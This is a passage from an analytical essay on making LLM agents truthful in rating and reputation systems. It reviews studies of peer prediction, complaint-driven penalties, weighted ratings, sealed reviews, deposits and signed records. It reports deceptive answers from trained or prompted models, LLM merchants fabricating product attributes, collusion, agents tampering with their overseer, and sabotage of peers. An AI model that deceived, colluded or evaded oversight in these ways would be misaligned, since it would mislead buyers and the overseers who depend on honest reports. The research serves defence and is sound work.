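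### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction to score models' answers to exam questions. A small "expert" model, without access to the correct answer, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then estimates it again after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the resulting increase in the log probability of the first participant's answer.

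In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge.

Ordinary judges did worse than chance when a deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the question alone, so it relies heavily on the answer it reads. An honest answer therefore improves its prediction a lot, while a deceptive one makes it much worse.

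The results were uneven, however. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model competed, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved. Across subfields, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. Deciding whether a refusal was justified is probably more like the humanities questions than mathematics, where a chain of reasoning gives the expert much more evidence.

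Qiu and colleagues also varied how many of four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or more scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues call protection against collusion an open problem. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which agents tamper with the overseer that scores them.

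In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, models deceived because prompts or training made them do so. None of them rated a rival or stood to gain from a rival's losses, so it remains unclear whether these rewards could outweigh a real incentive to lie.

### CARP: a penalty based on noisy complaints

A platform may have complaints but no second witness to check them against. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market in which LLM merchants write their own product listings. Each merchant sees some of its product's true attributes and can advertise more than those. Buyers prefer listings with more attractive attributes, so a merchant can win sales by inventing them.

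Asking merchants to be honest had little effect. The prompt told them to list only attributes that the product had, but under competitive pressure 63% to 80% of the attributes they added were still false. One of the pressure prompts made winning the merchant's only objective, and another told it to ignore generic disclaimers, which a model could take to include the honesty instruction. The figures may partly reflect which of two conflicting instructions a model followed. Of six wordings, only a warning that lies would lead to complaints and a penalty helped much, and only with two of the four models. Under the pressure to win, this warning lowered the share of false attributes to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Gemma 3 27B stayed at 81% and Llama 3.3 70B at 72%.

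#### The penalty

Yang and colleagues' mechanism, CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty), lowers a merchant's reputation after each round by

k(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the share the platform tolerates, r is the merchant's current reputation between 0 and 1, and k sets the overall strength. Reputation also recovers a little each round, and merchants with a lower reputation sell less.

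In the simulation, satisfied buyers complain by mistake about 5% of the time, so the platform protects honest merchants by ignoring complaint rates up to about 7.5%. It can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the merchants with the fewest complaints, provided that most merchants are nearly honest.

The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for merchants with a good reputation. Buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully, so the same number of lies leads to fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues set λ to about 3.6. A merchant with a 20% complaint rate exceeds the tolerated level by 12.5 percentage points, so its penalty is 0.125k at the lowest reputation and 0.575k at the highest. The platform can't measure how much less carefully buyers check trusted merchants, so λ is based on an assumption.

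Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 89% under a version of CARP with no tolerated level.

#### When lying is free

To find out whether merchants were responding to the penalty, Yang and colleagues compared four conditions.

| Condition | Penalty for complaints | Note to the merchant | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is free | no | none | baseline |
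| Lying is free, with a placebo | no | general advice to review its listing | almost none |
| CARP with a placebo | yes | general advice to review its listing | almost none |
| CARP with a targeted note | yes | its reputation and sales fell after its last change | large fall |

The penalty alone hardly changed what merchants wrote. It protected buyers mainly by reducing the liars' sales. Fabrication fell only when merchants also got the targeted note, which the researchers call SPARC. When the note stayed in the prompt, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. When it did not stay in the prompt, merchants began lying again once their reputation recovered.

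Yang and colleagues interpret this as honesty out of self-interest, because merchants lied when lying carried no penalty and stopped when it reduced their sales. But the note also included an instruction to reverse their last change, so a merchant could become more honest just by following it, even though it never mentioned honesty. The merchants' explanations do suggest self-interest, since 62% to 80% of them linked a fall in reputation or sales to a claim the merchant had added, but the note had already given merchants most of this explanation.

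#### False complaints

A perfectly calculating merchant could lie just enough to stay within the tolerated level. This would mislead only about 2% of buyers in the standard setting, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. LLM merchants told to try this misjudged the limit and lost much of their reputation.

The market had no false complaints by rivals, and CARP looks vulnerable to them. An honest merchant already has a complaint rate of about 5%. If a rival controls just 2.6% of the merchant's buyer accounts and they all complain, the rate rises to 7.5%. Each complaint beyond that lowers the merchant's reputation, and the loss is greatest for merchants with the highest reputations.

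In the donation game, a complaint would come from a recipient whom the donor refused. CARP restores a rating gap under image scoring if refused recipients complain more often than helped ones and rivals do not interfere. CARP is harder to use under standing because a bad recipient can complain about a justified refusal. Suppose 5% of recipients are bad, a discriminator refuses them all, and each of them complains. If 5% of the others complain by mistake, the discriminator's complaint rate is almost 10%, above the tolerated level. The platform could raise that level to about 15%, but a selfish donor could then refuse 10% of recipients, good or bad, without penalty.

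### Weighting ratings by the rater's reputation

Reputation systems can also give less weight to ratings from agents with poor reputations. EigenTrust, a 2003 method for file-sharing networks, weights each agent's ratings by that agent's trust score. This score is itself a weighted average of the ratings the agent receives, so the system repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

Weighting ratings by the rater's chance of having a good reputation works if liars also behave badly as donors. In a population of 80% honest discriminators and 20% liars who never help, with public reputations and 5% assessment errors, this weighting cuts the liars' share of influence from 20% to about 6% under both image scoring and simple standing.

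If the liars help everyone and slander only one rival, weighting does not reduce their influence. Under simple standing, they are as likely as the discriminators to have a good reputation, so their share of influence stays at 20%. Under image scoring, that share rises to 23% because discriminators lower their own reputations by refusing to help bad recipients. The rival's rating gap then falls from 0.72 to 0.69, so weighting is slightly harmful on balance.

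*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that build up trust before they start to lie. The system combines several agents' answers to the same question. A vote weighted by past reputation can choose a wrong answer from three trusted agents over the right answer from seven less trusted ones. MiniRep therefore adjusts each agent's weight by how well its current answer agrees with the others and how a small language model judges that answer. It also caps the combined influence of agents running on the same model, so that one owner can't dominate by adding copies.

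On a set of mathematics problems, MiniRep was right 62% of the time when some agents were malicious, compared with 54% for the best alternative. It beat every alternative, including EigenTrust, in 84 of 112 test conditions, which combined seven kinds of attack with different mixes of models and choices of malicious agents. But a verifier can assess a mathematical solution by reading it, which it can't do with a claim that Ben refused to help. The cap on copies would still be useful in a rating system if the platform knows which model each agent runs on.

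### Blind reviews against retaliation

Fear of retaliation leads raters to praise agents that refused them. A platform can reduce this fear by hiding both parties' ratings until both have submitted or a deadline has passed. Miller and colleagues' platform likewise reveals ratings only after all raters have reported.

Suppose Ben refuses to help Ana. If he can see her rating before giving his own, he can reward praise and punish criticism. If the ratings are sealed, he may still rate her badly because he can guess what she will write, but her praise can't get her a better rating. She therefore has no reason to lie for him. If fear had led raters to call 30% of refusals good, sealing the ratings would raise the gap by 0.30 under image scoring, and by the same amount for unjustified refusals under standing.

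Sealing doesn't stop raters who want to harm a rival. Once Ben has read Ana's rating, he can also retaliate by refusing her or rating her badly the next time they meet. The platform could publish ratings in anonymous batches to make this harder.

Hiding the name of the agent under review may reduce favouritism too. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve LLM agents graded each other's answers, and the scores changed when graders could see whose answer it was. Under the standing norm, the platform would still have to show raters the recipient's reputation. Blind review also can't remove motives raters already have. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) studied peer review in which scores decide who gets access, which turns reviewers into competitors. LLM agents sabotaged members of their own group, which a payoff-based model had not predicted.

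### Deposits that liars lose

A platform can require raters to put down a deposit and confiscate it if they lie. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes such deposits in a design for regulating LLM agents. Agents that make dishonest reports can also lose reputation and access to future work.

The deposit has to be large if lies are hard to prove. Suppose a lie is worth 3 points to the rater and the platform can prove one lie in ten. The rater keeps the 3 points even if caught, so the deposit must exceed 30 points to make lying unprofitable. If the platform also mistakenly takes the deposits of 1% of honest raters, they lose about 0.3 points per report on average. Raters who gain nothing from reporting would then do better not to report.

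Even a large deposit won't deter raters from lying if nobody can prove they lied. Hu and colleagues' system looks for contradictions between agents' messages, but if Ana reports that Ben refused to help and Ben claims he helped, the contradiction doesn't reveal who lied. The researchers measured how well the system detected attacks and how quickly it stored records, but they didn't test whether deposits made raters honest.

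With reliable evidence of what the donor did and, for standing, of the recipient's reputation, deposits can restore the gap under either rule.

### Signed transaction records

Hu and colleagues also have each agent sign its records with a private key. The system groups the records into batches of 128 and stores a digital fingerprint of each batch on a blockchain. An agent can't later deny having sent a record, and nobody can alter one unnoticed. Hu and colleagues point out that a signature doesn't guarantee that the record is true.

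The records are most useful when they come from the transaction itself. If the recipient signs a request and the donor's payment goes through the platform, a request without a payment shows that the donor didn't help. The platform can then apply image scoring without asking anyone for a rating, which closes almost the whole gap. This works only for help that the platform can measure.

A signed record doesn't show whether a refusal was justified. To find out, the platform would have to trace the recipient's earlier refusals, and one missing transaction could change the answer. The donor may also have refused because it had nothing left to give or because the request looked fraudulent, and the record would look the same as for a selfish refusal. Under the standing rule, signed records therefore restore the gap only if they cover everyone's history and the rule needs no other facts.

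Colluders can also create accurate records of meaningless help. Two agents that refuse everyone else can pass the same payment back and forth, and both image scoring and simple standing will count each transfer as a good deed. Sugden's original rule prevents this if both agents are already in bad standing, because they can regain good standing only by helping someone who has it.
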